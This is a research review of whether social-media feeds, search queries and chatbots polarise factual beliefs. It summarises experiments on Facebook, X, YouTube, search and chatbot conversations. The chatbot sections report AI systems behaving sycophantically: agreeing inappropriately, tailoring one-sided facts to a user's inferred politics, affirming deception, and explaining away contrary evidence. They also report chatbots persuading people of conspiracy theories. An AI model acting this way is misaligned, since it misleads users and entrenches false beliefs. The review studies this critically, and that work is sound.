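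Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) also found, in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, that small payments for correct answers and for "don't know" sharply reduced the differences between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. They conclude that the gulf in factual beliefs "may be more illusory than real". Someone who will admit for a small sum that she doesn't know is far less certain than the permanently divided agents in the models.

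Later work is less reassuring. Matthew Graham reanalysed 44 studies, covering 242 survey questions, that had tried to reduce this kind of partisan answering. Such answering explains only about a quarter of the bias, according to a summary, *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*, so most of the measured disagreement remains after attempts to remove it. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports on a study which found that the parties' different views of the economy after the 2024 election may also be sincere.

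Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior*, let people look for information before they answered questions. Paying people to answer correctly reduced the partisan gap in answers only modestly and did not change partisan differences in where people looked. This matters for tailoring because a reward for accuracy can't do much if people trust a slanted source to tell them what is accurate.

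Researchers also disagree about what a changed answer means. *Expressive Survey Responding*, a critical review, argues that evidence of insincere answers is limited and ambiguous. It suggests that partisans use factual claims as interchangeable justifications for loyalties that hardly change, so someone who gives up one claim for money may rely on another. Payment could also hide sincere disagreement. A person who distrusts official statistics might give the official figure to earn two dollars and still not believe it.

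The experiments suggest that the split in factual belief is real but smaller than surveys indicate. They don't show that costs correct beliefs. Prior and colleagues didn't tell participants how many answers they had got right until the end, so the payments couldn't have taught them anything about the economy while they were answering. The money led people to give answers they already knew or could work out, but correcting a sincere false belief takes evidence they don't yet have.

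### When the system interprets the results too

So far, w has counted evidence that the system can't influence. A user loses some of that protection when she asks a chatbot to interpret her own results. Suppose a patient who doubts a new blood-pressure drug tries it for a month. Her readings fall, and she pastes them into a chatbot and says the drug doesn't seem to be doing much. A sycophantic chatbot might reply that she has probably been less stressed lately, or that home monitors are unreliable. Either explanation could be true, but if she accepts it, she will give no weight to her best evidence about the drug.

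The filter model can show how much this matters. Let r be the probability that the chatbot explains away a result that contradicts the user's view, and suppose she then ignores that result. If a system also hides every contrary item, the experience she needs rises to:

**w > (1 − q)/(q(1 − r) − (1 − q))**

With q = 0.6, she needs more than 2 results per item if the chatbot explains nothing away, more than 5 if it explains away 20% of contrary results, and more than 20 if it explains away 30%. Once r reaches one third, no amount of experience is enough, and above that limit more experience makes her more wrong. The filter had the same threshold at this signal quality. As with misreading, the limit is halved if she counts contrary results as support for her view.

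A chatbot could also help correct a false belief. People misread their own results even without a chatbot, and an impartial one might point out that a month of lower readings is hard to dismiss. Which effect is more common depends on how sycophantic the chatbot is and how the user phrases the question.

No published experiment seems to have tested what happens when a chatbot interprets results that users have obtained themselves. In Batista and Griffiths's 2-4-6 experiment, the chatbot chose the examples, and participants interpreted them on their own. Hayes and colleagues' players watched someone who shared their mistake, but that person never commented on the players' results. The bee game could be adapted to test this. Players would get feedback on every bee, which normally keeps nearly all players out of the trap, and a chatbot that knew each player's current rule would explain every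 result.

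## Do the recommender systems in use split people's beliefs?

No experiment has shown that a commercial feed causes a stable split over a matter of fact. None has run long enough, or measured factual beliefs closely enough, to detect one. Experiments have found that feeds can change people's policy opinions and their feelings about political opponents, usually by small amounts.

### What do feeds select for?

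The filter in the earlier model hides items because they contradict the user's view. Commercial platforms instead choose posts largely by predicting engagement, such as views, clicks and watch time, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). A post can get a user's attention because she agrees with it or because it makes her angry. Someone who doubts vaccines might see a doctor's post mocking vaccine doubters, because they tend to reply to it. Stray and colleagues cite research in which toxic posts, and posts hostile to the other side, got more engagement. They also cite a study by Milli and colleagues (2025) in which political tweets recommended by Twitter's algorithm left users angry or sad.

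Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, compared the posts that the same people would see in X's algorithmic feed and in its chronological feed, which shows the latest posts from accounts they follow. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. The political mix also differed:

| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
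|---|---|---|
| Posts from news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Conservative share of political posts, for Democrats | 5.4% | 9.3% |
| Conservative share of political posts, for Republicans and independents | 52.4% | 54.2% |

X's algorithm showed Democrats more conservative posts, whereas a filter that hid opposing views would have shown them fewer. It did tailor feeds in one respect, by promoting activists from the user's own side more strongly than those from the other side. Even so, most of the one-sidedness in Democrats' feeds came from the accounts they chose to follow.

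Facebook feeds were also one-sided. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) found that in mid-2020 the median American user got 50.4% of content from sources that shared their political leaning and 14.7% from sources with the opposite leaning. If the two sides had posted equally often, these shares would correspond to a filter strength of about 0.7. In the filter model, that is enough to keep a naive user mistaken unless the evidence is fairly clear.

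The comparison is loose, however, because a "source" here is a friend, page or group, and everything it posts counts, including holiday photos. Only about 7% of what the median user saw was about politics. About one in five people got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources, so fairly few were close to seeing only like-minded sources.

### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

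Two large experiments changed people's feeds for three months around the 2020 US presidential election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the default Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes, dislike of opponents and political knowledge didn't change detectably.

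Nyhan and colleagues kept the algorithm but moved content from like-minded sources down the feed. Among their 23,377 participants, those with the altered feed got 36.2% of their content from such sources, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The change had no measurable effect on any of eight outcomes, including dislike of opponents, how extreme people's ideology was, and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

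This is some of the best evidence against the idea that like-minded content on Facebook polarizes people quickly. It is weaker evidence about the filter model, because the like-minded content that was removed was mostly replaced by politically neutral content, and people saw only modestly more from the other side. Suppose 60 of 100 items on some question point to the truth, and a filter hides 70% of those from a user who is mistaken. She sees 18 items that point to the truth and 40 that mislead her. Removing a third of the misleading items leaves about 27, so she would still move away from the truth, but more slowly.

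### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for the others the recommendations were split evenly between the two sides.

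People watched for 23 minutes on average and then answered questions about policy. The slanted recommendations made little difference to their answers. The largest significant effect was 0.05 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and most effects were indistinguishable from zero. The effects on dislike of opponents were also indistinguishable from zero. In the fourth experiment, a sequence of increasingly extreme videos changed opinions no more than a sequence of videos that were all equally extreme.

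The slant changed what people watched only a little. It raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. Each person made at most four choices, so the difference was at most about a quarter of a video for liberals and half a video for conservatives. A difference that small would have had little effect on people's beliefs even if the videos were fairly persuasive.

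The results for moderates fit the filter model better. Liu and colleagues randomly assigned them a liberal or a conservative video to watch first. When the recommendations were slanted, those who started with a conservative video chose far fewer liberal videos afterwards and ended up with slightly more conservative opinions. When the recommendations were balanced, the first video had no discernible effect on their choices or opinions. This resembles how the first few items a filter shows an undecided user can create a lasting lean, but participants answered the final survey right after watching, so nobody knows whether the difference grew or faded.

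### Changing how much hostility people see

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues studied hostile content instead of like-minded content. *Science* published the study as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). A browser extension sent the X feeds of 1,256 people to a language model, which identified posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down some people's feeds and added more of them to others' for a week.

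On a feeling thermometer from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than a separate control group. The experiment did not measure factual beliefs or policy opinions.

Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Ranking by engagement could therefore show people more hostility just by showing them more political posts.

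Stray and colleagues ran a longer test between September 2024 and February 2025, with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. Their extension applied one of five alternative ranking methods. One method moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning and moved down insults and outrage. Another added posts from 95 credible news organizations with varied political leanings. Taken together, the five methods reduced an index of dislike by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by 1.5 degrees.

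None of the methods improved people's knowledge of the news, even the one that added news. A change in feelings about opponents therefore doesn't show that factual beliefs have changed. But knowing the news is different from having accurate views on disputed questions, and the study didn't test the accuracy of those views in detail. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones.

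### Do the effects last when the algorithm is switched off?

The best evidence comes from Gauthier and colleagues, who paid X users in the United States to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could test the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

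Switching it on made opinions more conservative. These are the results for people who started with the chronological feed:

| | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

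Neither dislike of opponents nor party identification changed. The study measured opinions about policy and current events, so it doesn't show whether factual beliefs changed. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, while Democrats' views hardly moved. If so, the algorithm could have widened the gap between the parties while showing both more conservative content. However, the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

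Switching the algorithm off didn't move opinions back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had changed whom people followed. People who switched to the algorithm were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts would also appear in a chronological feed. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 60% higher in these people's chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched.

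In this case, switching off the algorithm leaves part of the filter in place, because the user's own list of accounts is now part of it. This could also explain why chronological feeds had no detectable effect on opinions in the Facebook and Instagram experiment, whose participants had already been using the algorithmic feeds.

The evidence for persistence is indirect, however, because nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again. Gauthier and colleagues compared people who had chosen the chronological feed with people who had kept the default, and these groups may react differently to the same posts. The results held up when they adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for personality. The algorithm may never have had much effect on the people who kept the default, in which case there was nothing to reverse.

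Even if the opinions persisted, they may have depended on a continuing supply of one-sided posts. To find out whether mistrust would keep people divided without the filter, researchers would have to give both sides the same evidence and see whether they still disagreed.

#### Echo chambers without a recommender

People's own choices of whom to follow might create one-sided feeds as well as preserve them. *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* showed this in a simulation. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, found something similar on a simulated platform where language models played the users and could post, repost and follow each other. Partisan echo chambers formed even though no algorithm matched posts to the users' opinions. Six remedies, including chronological feeds, produced modest improvements at best.

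An earlier simulation by Törnberg and colleagues (2023) also used language models to stand in for users. Stray and colleagues cite it as evidence that different algorithms could reduce polarization, so simulations of this kind have had mixed results.

Language models may not behave like the people they simulate. A model asked to play a conservative draws on text by and about conservatives, much of it from people who write about politics far more than most voters do. It may therefore choose whom to follow based on politics more consistently than a real person, who also follows friends and football clubs. If a written profile fixes each simulated user's politics, the simulation can show who ends up following whom, but not whether the feed would change anyone's beliefs.

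### What can short experiments detect?

The experiments measured different things over very different periods:

| Experiment | Time with the changed feed | Factual belief | Policy opinions | Dislike of opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, chronological feed | 3 months | No detectable effect on political knowledge | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Facebook, fewer like-minded sources | 3 months | No measurable effect on belief in false claims | No measurable effect | No measurable effect |
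| Copy of YouTube, slanted recommendations | About 23 minutes | Not measured | Little or no effect | No detectable effect |
| X, fewer or more hostile posts | 7 days | Not measured | Not measured | Changed by 2 to 2.5 degrees |
| X, algorithm switched on or off | 7 weeks | Not measured | More conservative when switched on, no change when switched off | No detectable effect |
| Facebook, Reddit and X, alternative rankings | Up to 6 months | No effect on news knowledge | Not a main outcome | Fell by 0.03 standard deviations |

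A short experiment can easily miss a slow effect. Suppose a feed moved people's beliefs apart by 0.03 standard deviations every three months. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 or more, so they would probably have missed it. If the effect kept accumulating for ten years, it would reach 1.2 standard deviations, a very large change. But the effect might instead level off after a few months, and a three-month experiment can't show which would happen.

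An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If 5% of participants had moved by one standard deviation and the rest not at all, the average would have moved by only 0.05 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out a small, highly susceptible group. Enke's finding that some people ignore selection completely makes such a group plausible.

These experiments also changed the feeds of only scattered individuals, whose friends, favourite journalists and politicians carried on as before. If a platform changed everyone's feed, people would post different things and influence each other differently. Stray and colleagues expect this would increase the benefits of their rankings. By the same reasoning, an experiment on individuals could underestimate the harm an existing algorithm does.

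The null results count against claims that feeds radicalize most users quickly. Nothing here is evidence of a slower effect, so anyone who proposes one still has to find some.

Positive results from short experiments have the opposite limitation, because a change that appears within a week may disappear just as fast. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, hostile posts made people angrier and sadder while they used the feed, but the effect on their emotions was no longer significant in a survey the day after the experiment ended. Their feelings toward the other party had still changed in that survey, and the researchers didn't check again later. Those feelings moved in either direction depending on what people saw that week, so they don't look like fixed attitudes.

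Stray and colleagues describe their results as sustainable because a platform could keep using a better ranking method indefinitely. But the study doesn't show whether the change would last if the ranking went back to normal.

### When a search query does the tailoring

The closest test of evidence that follows a person's prior belief comes from studies of search engines. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. Someone who suspects that coffee is unhealthy might search for "caffeine health risks", while someone who thinks it is good for them might search for "caffeine health benefits", and they get different evidence even if the search engine knows nothing about them.

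When participants wrote their own queries, between 9% and 34% of queries on each of six topics leaned to one side. The lean correlated weakly with people's prior beliefs, at 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation was higher, at 0.34, when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of that group said they had worded their query to confirm what they already believed, so most of the lean seems to have been unintentional.

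Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to opposite queries, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad", to measure the effect of the results themselves. The two groups' beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of their queries on all six topics, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. These effects are much larger than those in the feed experiments, perhaps because people had to read several results about one question and then answered it immediately.

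The effect also extended to people's choices. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who had searched for the benefits of caffeine took home a caffeinated energy drink instead of a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

#### Do people allow for the wording of their own query?

Search engine users know what they asked for, so they could be informed users. Someone who searches for risks should learn less from a list of risks than if the same list had come up in a neutral search. In one test, Leung and Urminsky showed 251 people identical results and told each person that they came from a query about benefits, risks or both. Beliefs afterwards didn't differ detectably between the three groups, which suggests that people didn't allow for the query's effect on the results.

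People assigned to the two caffeine queries ended up 1.67 points apart on the rating scale, but 0.87 points apart when the researchers first asked them to consider how the opposite query might have changed their beliefs. Simply having people search a second time didn't reduce the influence of their prior beliefs.

#### Does narrow searching create a split or slow down agreement?

In the most complete test, 751 people rated the health effects of caffeine and wrote a search query. Half then searched with their own query, and the other half with the broad query "caffeine health benefits and risks". Afterwards, everyone rated caffeine again. People whose first ratings differed by one point differed on average by 0.64 points after using their own queries, and by 0.55 points after using the broad one.

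On these figures, two people who started four points apart would end up about 2.6 points apart after their own, narrower searches and 2.2 after the broad search. Some of this apparent agreement may come from imprecise ratings, since an unusually high or low answer tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Still, the result looks more like a filter below its threshold, which delays agreement, than one that drives people apart.

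Broader results changed people's beliefs even when they wrote the queries themselves. In an experiment on how age affects thinking, Leung and Urminsky's own search engine secretly replaced some people's results with a mixture of positive and negative ones. Those people rated older people's abilities more favourably (3.88 on average) than people who got results for their own query (3.28). They also found their results just as useful and relevant. A chatbot that gave broad answers similarly changed people's beliefs, compared with one that gave narrow answers.

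These people didn't mistrust the evidence they had been missing, so they were in a bubble and not an echo chamber. But Leung and Urminsky mostly chose topics on which people's beliefs were easy to change, and they warn that broader search results may change beliefs less on politically divisive questions. They also measured beliefs right after a search. In everyday life people search repeatedly, and each search can affect how they word the next. No study has followed that process long enough to see whether people with different priors eventually agree.

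## Do the chatbots in use split people's beliefs?

The evidence so far suggests that a conversation with an ordinary chatbot doesn't push people's beliefs further apart, and may bring them closer together. When researchers instruct chatbots to agree with users, though, the conversations can make users' political attitudes more extreme. No study seems to have followed people with opposing beliefs for long enough to detect a stable split.

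Some researchers predict that a chatbot that agrees with everyone will strengthen whatever each user already believes, as in the Bayesian models of sycophancy. Others predict that people who used to rely on different newspapers and friends will all consult a few similar chatbots and end up with similar views. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reviews evidence that models from different companies give very similar answers to open-ended questions, perhaps because companies build and train them in similar ways. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, warn of both dangers. Which danger matters more depends largely on how much a chatbot's answers change with the person asking.

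### How often do chatbots agree when they shouldn't?

A chatbot that agrees with a user isn't necessarily being sycophantic. The user may be right, and her opinion can itself be evidence, so a chatbot that becomes slightly more confident after hearing it may be reasoning well. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separate sycophancy from this kind of reasoning by asking a model for a probability three times: with no opinion in the question, with an opinion from an unnamed third person, and with the same opinion from the user. If the probability shifts more for the user than for the third person, the extra shift is sycophancy. They found sycophancy in several models, on tasks such as predicting how a negotiation would end.

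Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as a failure only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. They sent 14 models 3,298 messages written to elicit agreement, some about facts and others about morality or the user's own abilities. The models failed between 0.18% and 47.88% of the time. They failed more often when the message suggested that the user was closed to disagreement (34.2% on average) than when it suggested that the user was open to it (14.0%).

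These rates fall on both sides of the threshold for a stable split among naive users. With Chandra and colleagues' parameters, that threshold is about 17%, whether the chatbot fabricates facts or picks from ten true ones. The comparison is rough because the messages were deliberately difficult, so the measured rates are higher than in everyday use, and because failing to challenge a claim isn't the same as finding the best argument for it.

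Newer models also differ widely in sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) scores models on conversations with several turns. Gemini 3.8 Flash got the worst score in 81 of 390 conversations and GPT-5.6 Sol in 50, compared with 12 each for GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Every model's most common failure was giving in to user pressure. Under an alternative "factual" prompt, every model failed less often, and almost all the remaining failures were mild.

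Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but this imbalance has not trended upward since 2024.

### What changes when a chatbot knows the user's politics?

Many chatbots now keep a profile of the user or remember earlier conversations. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. It rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The effect was also smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

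Those profiles described invented people, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used the real conversations of 38 American students, who each sent a chatbot about 90 messages over two weeks. The researchers generated new replies with and without this history. When the models gave personal advice, a memory profile increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1.

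The students also rated how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views. The history brought the explanations closer to a student's views only when the model could infer those views, and the difference was modest, about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred the views at least somewhat accurately for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%.

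Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether models show political sycophancy even when the user hasn't stated an opinion. They gave 13 models short, neutral news items on 450 policy questions and asked for comments. Some prompts also included a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion, or both. Three language models, two of which were among the 13 tested, then scored each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

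The group description alone moved every model toward the views it would predict for that group, by as much as 9 points to the right or 7 to the left. Most models also moved toward the user's stated opinion, but those that responded most to group descriptions tended to respond least to stated opinions. Kimi K2.5 moved sharply toward the views of the user's group and away from the user's stated opinions. A test that used only stated opinions would therefore have missed this model's main form of tailoring.

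The scoring models also checked how each comment favoured one side:

| What the model knew about the user | Comments that treated only one position as defensible | Comments that left out one side's facts or arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 9% |
| Political group | 30% | 20% |
| Opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

The last column resembles the truthful chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model, which misleads people by choosing among accurate facts. But Fu and colleagues told the language model in the prompt that it was writing for a user with a particular background, which may have encouraged tailoring. The questions were also about policy, where a language model can change its emphasis without getting any fact wrong.

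### Do agreeable chatbots make people more extreme?

Jain and colleagues describe an early study by Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in which people searched for political information more selectively when they used a language model. Sharma, Liao and Xiao called the result a "generative echo chamber". Part of the slant came from the users, as it does when people type one-sided queries into a search engine.

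The most direct test of the first prediction is *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), by Rathje, Ye and colleagues. Its three experiments involved 3,285 people. In the first, participants discussed gun control with versions of GPT-4o that were either sycophantic or not, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. The second added three other divisive topics.

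Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect. The one-sided selection of facts explained the change in attitudes, and validation explained why people enjoyed the conversations. This suggests that a chatbot could be warm and encouraging without polarizing its users if it gave them facts from both sides.

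Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This fits Gentzkow and Shapiro's account of why people trust sources that agree with them, and suggests that many users of sycophantic chatbots are naive about the slant.

These results show what chatbots can do when researchers tell them to be sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann report that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes. The experiments also measured attitudes, such as support for gun control, which can become more extreme without any change in factual belief.

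Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or illegal behaviour. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model about a personal conflict made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The study is strong evidence that chatbots can affect how people judge their own conduct, but it didn't measure factual beliefs, such as whether a vaccine is dangerous.

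#### Why a sycophantic chatbot can still bring people together

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the best test of how chatbots at their usual level of sycophancy affect people. Its 30 tasks included dividing money between savings and shares, estimating a tax bill, and judging a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. Participants said which way they were leaning, talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for up to four minutes, and then decided. In some tasks they decided without a chatbot.

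With its default instructions, the chatbot raised 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. It still narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings and made their answers more accurate in tasks with a right answer. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap. A version instructed to be more sycophantic devoted 77% of its arguments to the user's side and left the gap about as wide as it was without a chatbot.

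If the participants had simply counted arguments, as naive users in the filter model count items, both versions should have driven them apart. They may instead have discounted the flattery they expected, as users do in Conlon and Schwardmann's model. Consistent with this, the chatbot brought people who used AI at least weekly closer together than it did less frequent users. Conlon and Schwardmann found little support for another explanation, that people already knew the arguments for their own side and learned more from the opposing ones, because opposing arguments weren't more closely associated with convergence than supporting ones.

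However, most of the tasks were unrelated to party politics, and participants had little reason to be attached to their first answer to a question such as the size of a tax bill. The finding is therefore better evidence about practical questions than about climate change or election fraud.

#### Will users choose more agreement?

A chatbot's effect in a single conversation matters less if people later switch to one that agrees with them more. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the default one. These results are compatible because the default chatbot was already fairly agreeable. People may dislike being contradicted but want only so much agreement.

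The data that companies use to train chatbots also create some pressure toward agreement, but it seems weaker than common accounts of chatbot flattery suggest. In one large collection of paired replies, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people chose the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In the remaining pairs, the two replies were equally agreeable. In another collection, the difference was only 1.5 percentage points.

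### Do chatbots draw everyone toward the same view?

The best-known argument for the second prediction is John Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, March 2026). He used survey data on Americans' policy preferences and beliefs to test how popular chatbots shape political conversations. Grok nudged people toward the centre-right on average, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them toward the centre-left. All of them moved hardliners on both sides away from extreme positions, even when the chatbots had information about the user's political leanings.

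No real users took part, however. As James Rosen-Birch explains in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users and discuss political subjects with each chatbot. He then estimated each simulated user's final opinion as a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on the user's initial position and 20% on the chatbot's reply.

Rosen-Birch objects that the experiment Burn-Murdoch cites for this weighting doesn't support it. That experiment measured how much chatbots could change real people's views when researchers instructed the chatbots to persuade, which is weak evidence about ordinary conversations. He also doubts that one language model's response to another can stand in for a person changing her mind. Both objections are serious. His claim that Burn-Murdoch completely ignores sycophancy is less convincing, because the article does report results for chatbots that knew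 the user's leanings.

Another problem with the averaging is that it treats any reply milder than the user's own view as moderating. Suppose a hardliner is at 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a sycophantic chatbot gives a reply at 7. The formula moves her toward the centre, to 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.6. But the reply supported her side, and a real person might become more confident after reading it. In the Bayesian models, someone with a credence of 0.95 who hears one more supporting fact of the usual strength moves up to 0.97.

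Even if people do average, they can still end up in stable disagreement. Suppose another hardliner is at 1 and gets replies at 3. After one conversation, the gap between the two falls from 8 points to 7.2. If the replies stayed at 7 and 3, repeated conversations would eventually settle the two people at those positions, 4 points apart. They would fully agree only if the chatbot gave them both the same answer. People who used only Grok and people who used only ChatGPT could likewise settle at different positions.

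*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) was also a simulation study, but of group discussions. A language model instructed to be neutral made opinions in like-minded groups less extreme. The model influenced opinions most when it was personalized to the user's profile. If real groups behave similarly, the result for neutral chatbots would support the second prediction, but the more companies personalize their chatbots, the less certain it is that this result applies to them.

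### Can a conversation correct a false belief?

Experiments show that chatbots can make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect hadn't faded two months later. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

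These results bear on O'Connor and Weatherall's assumption about mistrust. If people gave no weight to a source whose view was far from their own, a chatbot that rejected their theory couldn't have changed their minds. Many participants may never have heard a detailed answer to their own evidence, which would put them in an epistemic bubble. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations worked even when participants thought they were talking to a human, so the effect probably doesn't depend on people trusting a machine more than a human opponent.

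Chatbots can also persuade people of falsehoods. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. Arguing for the theory raised belief about as much as arguing against it lowered belief. A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase, so the new beliefs didn't withstand contrary evidence. A sycophantic chatbot wouldn't offer such a correction unless the user asked for it.

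How a chatbot disagrees may also matter. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes two experiments by Hruschka and Appel, in which a chatbot challenged the political views of 1,035 Americans. People's views became less extreme and their feelings toward opponents improved after they talked to a version that acknowledged their position, asked questions and paraphrased what they said.

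### What happens over weeks of ordinary use?

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. Velez and colleagues instead built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday purposes. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This continued for eight weeks.

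The covert arguments moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants had a single open conversation about basic income at the end of the study, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. The weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the covert effect.

One reason was that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added features to encourage discussion of the economy. When basic income did come up, the chatbot usually made only a brief remark. Users who were likely to encounter more of these arguments didn't change their opinions more.

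The chatbot in this experiment argued against people's views, whereas a sycophantic one would support them. The results still suggest that slanted passing remarks have little effect on most people. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, showing that about 5.75% of Americans' conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have about 30 a year on all these subjects combined. Both strengthening of priors and convergence would therefore be slow for a typical user, though they could be much faster for someone who discusses one theory with a chatbot every night.

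Velez and colleagues also ran a smaller test that gives some idea of how long a slant's effect lasts. They asked people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they instructed to present social media favourably to some users. Those users' opinions were 0.168 standard deviations more favourable than those of users who got a balanced account. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, more than half the original.

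Other long studies with real users have looked at different outcomes. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people through 12 conversations over three weeks with sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbots, but the conversations were about personal advice. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) examines where people who talked to ChatGPT every day for four weeks prefer to get emotional support. *Tailored to you* (2026) compared personalized and ordinary models over five days and found that the personalized ones affected how people sought advice and shared information. This could affect beliefs later, since someone who confides more in a chatbot gives it more to tailor its answers to.

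Companies have replaced many of the models in these experiments. Rathje and colleagues' first experiment used GPT-4o, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, while *FIGS* already covers GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Measurements of how often a model flatters its users can therefore go out of date within months. Findings about how people respond to one-sided facts should last longer, unless people learn to distrust chatbots or get used to relying on them.

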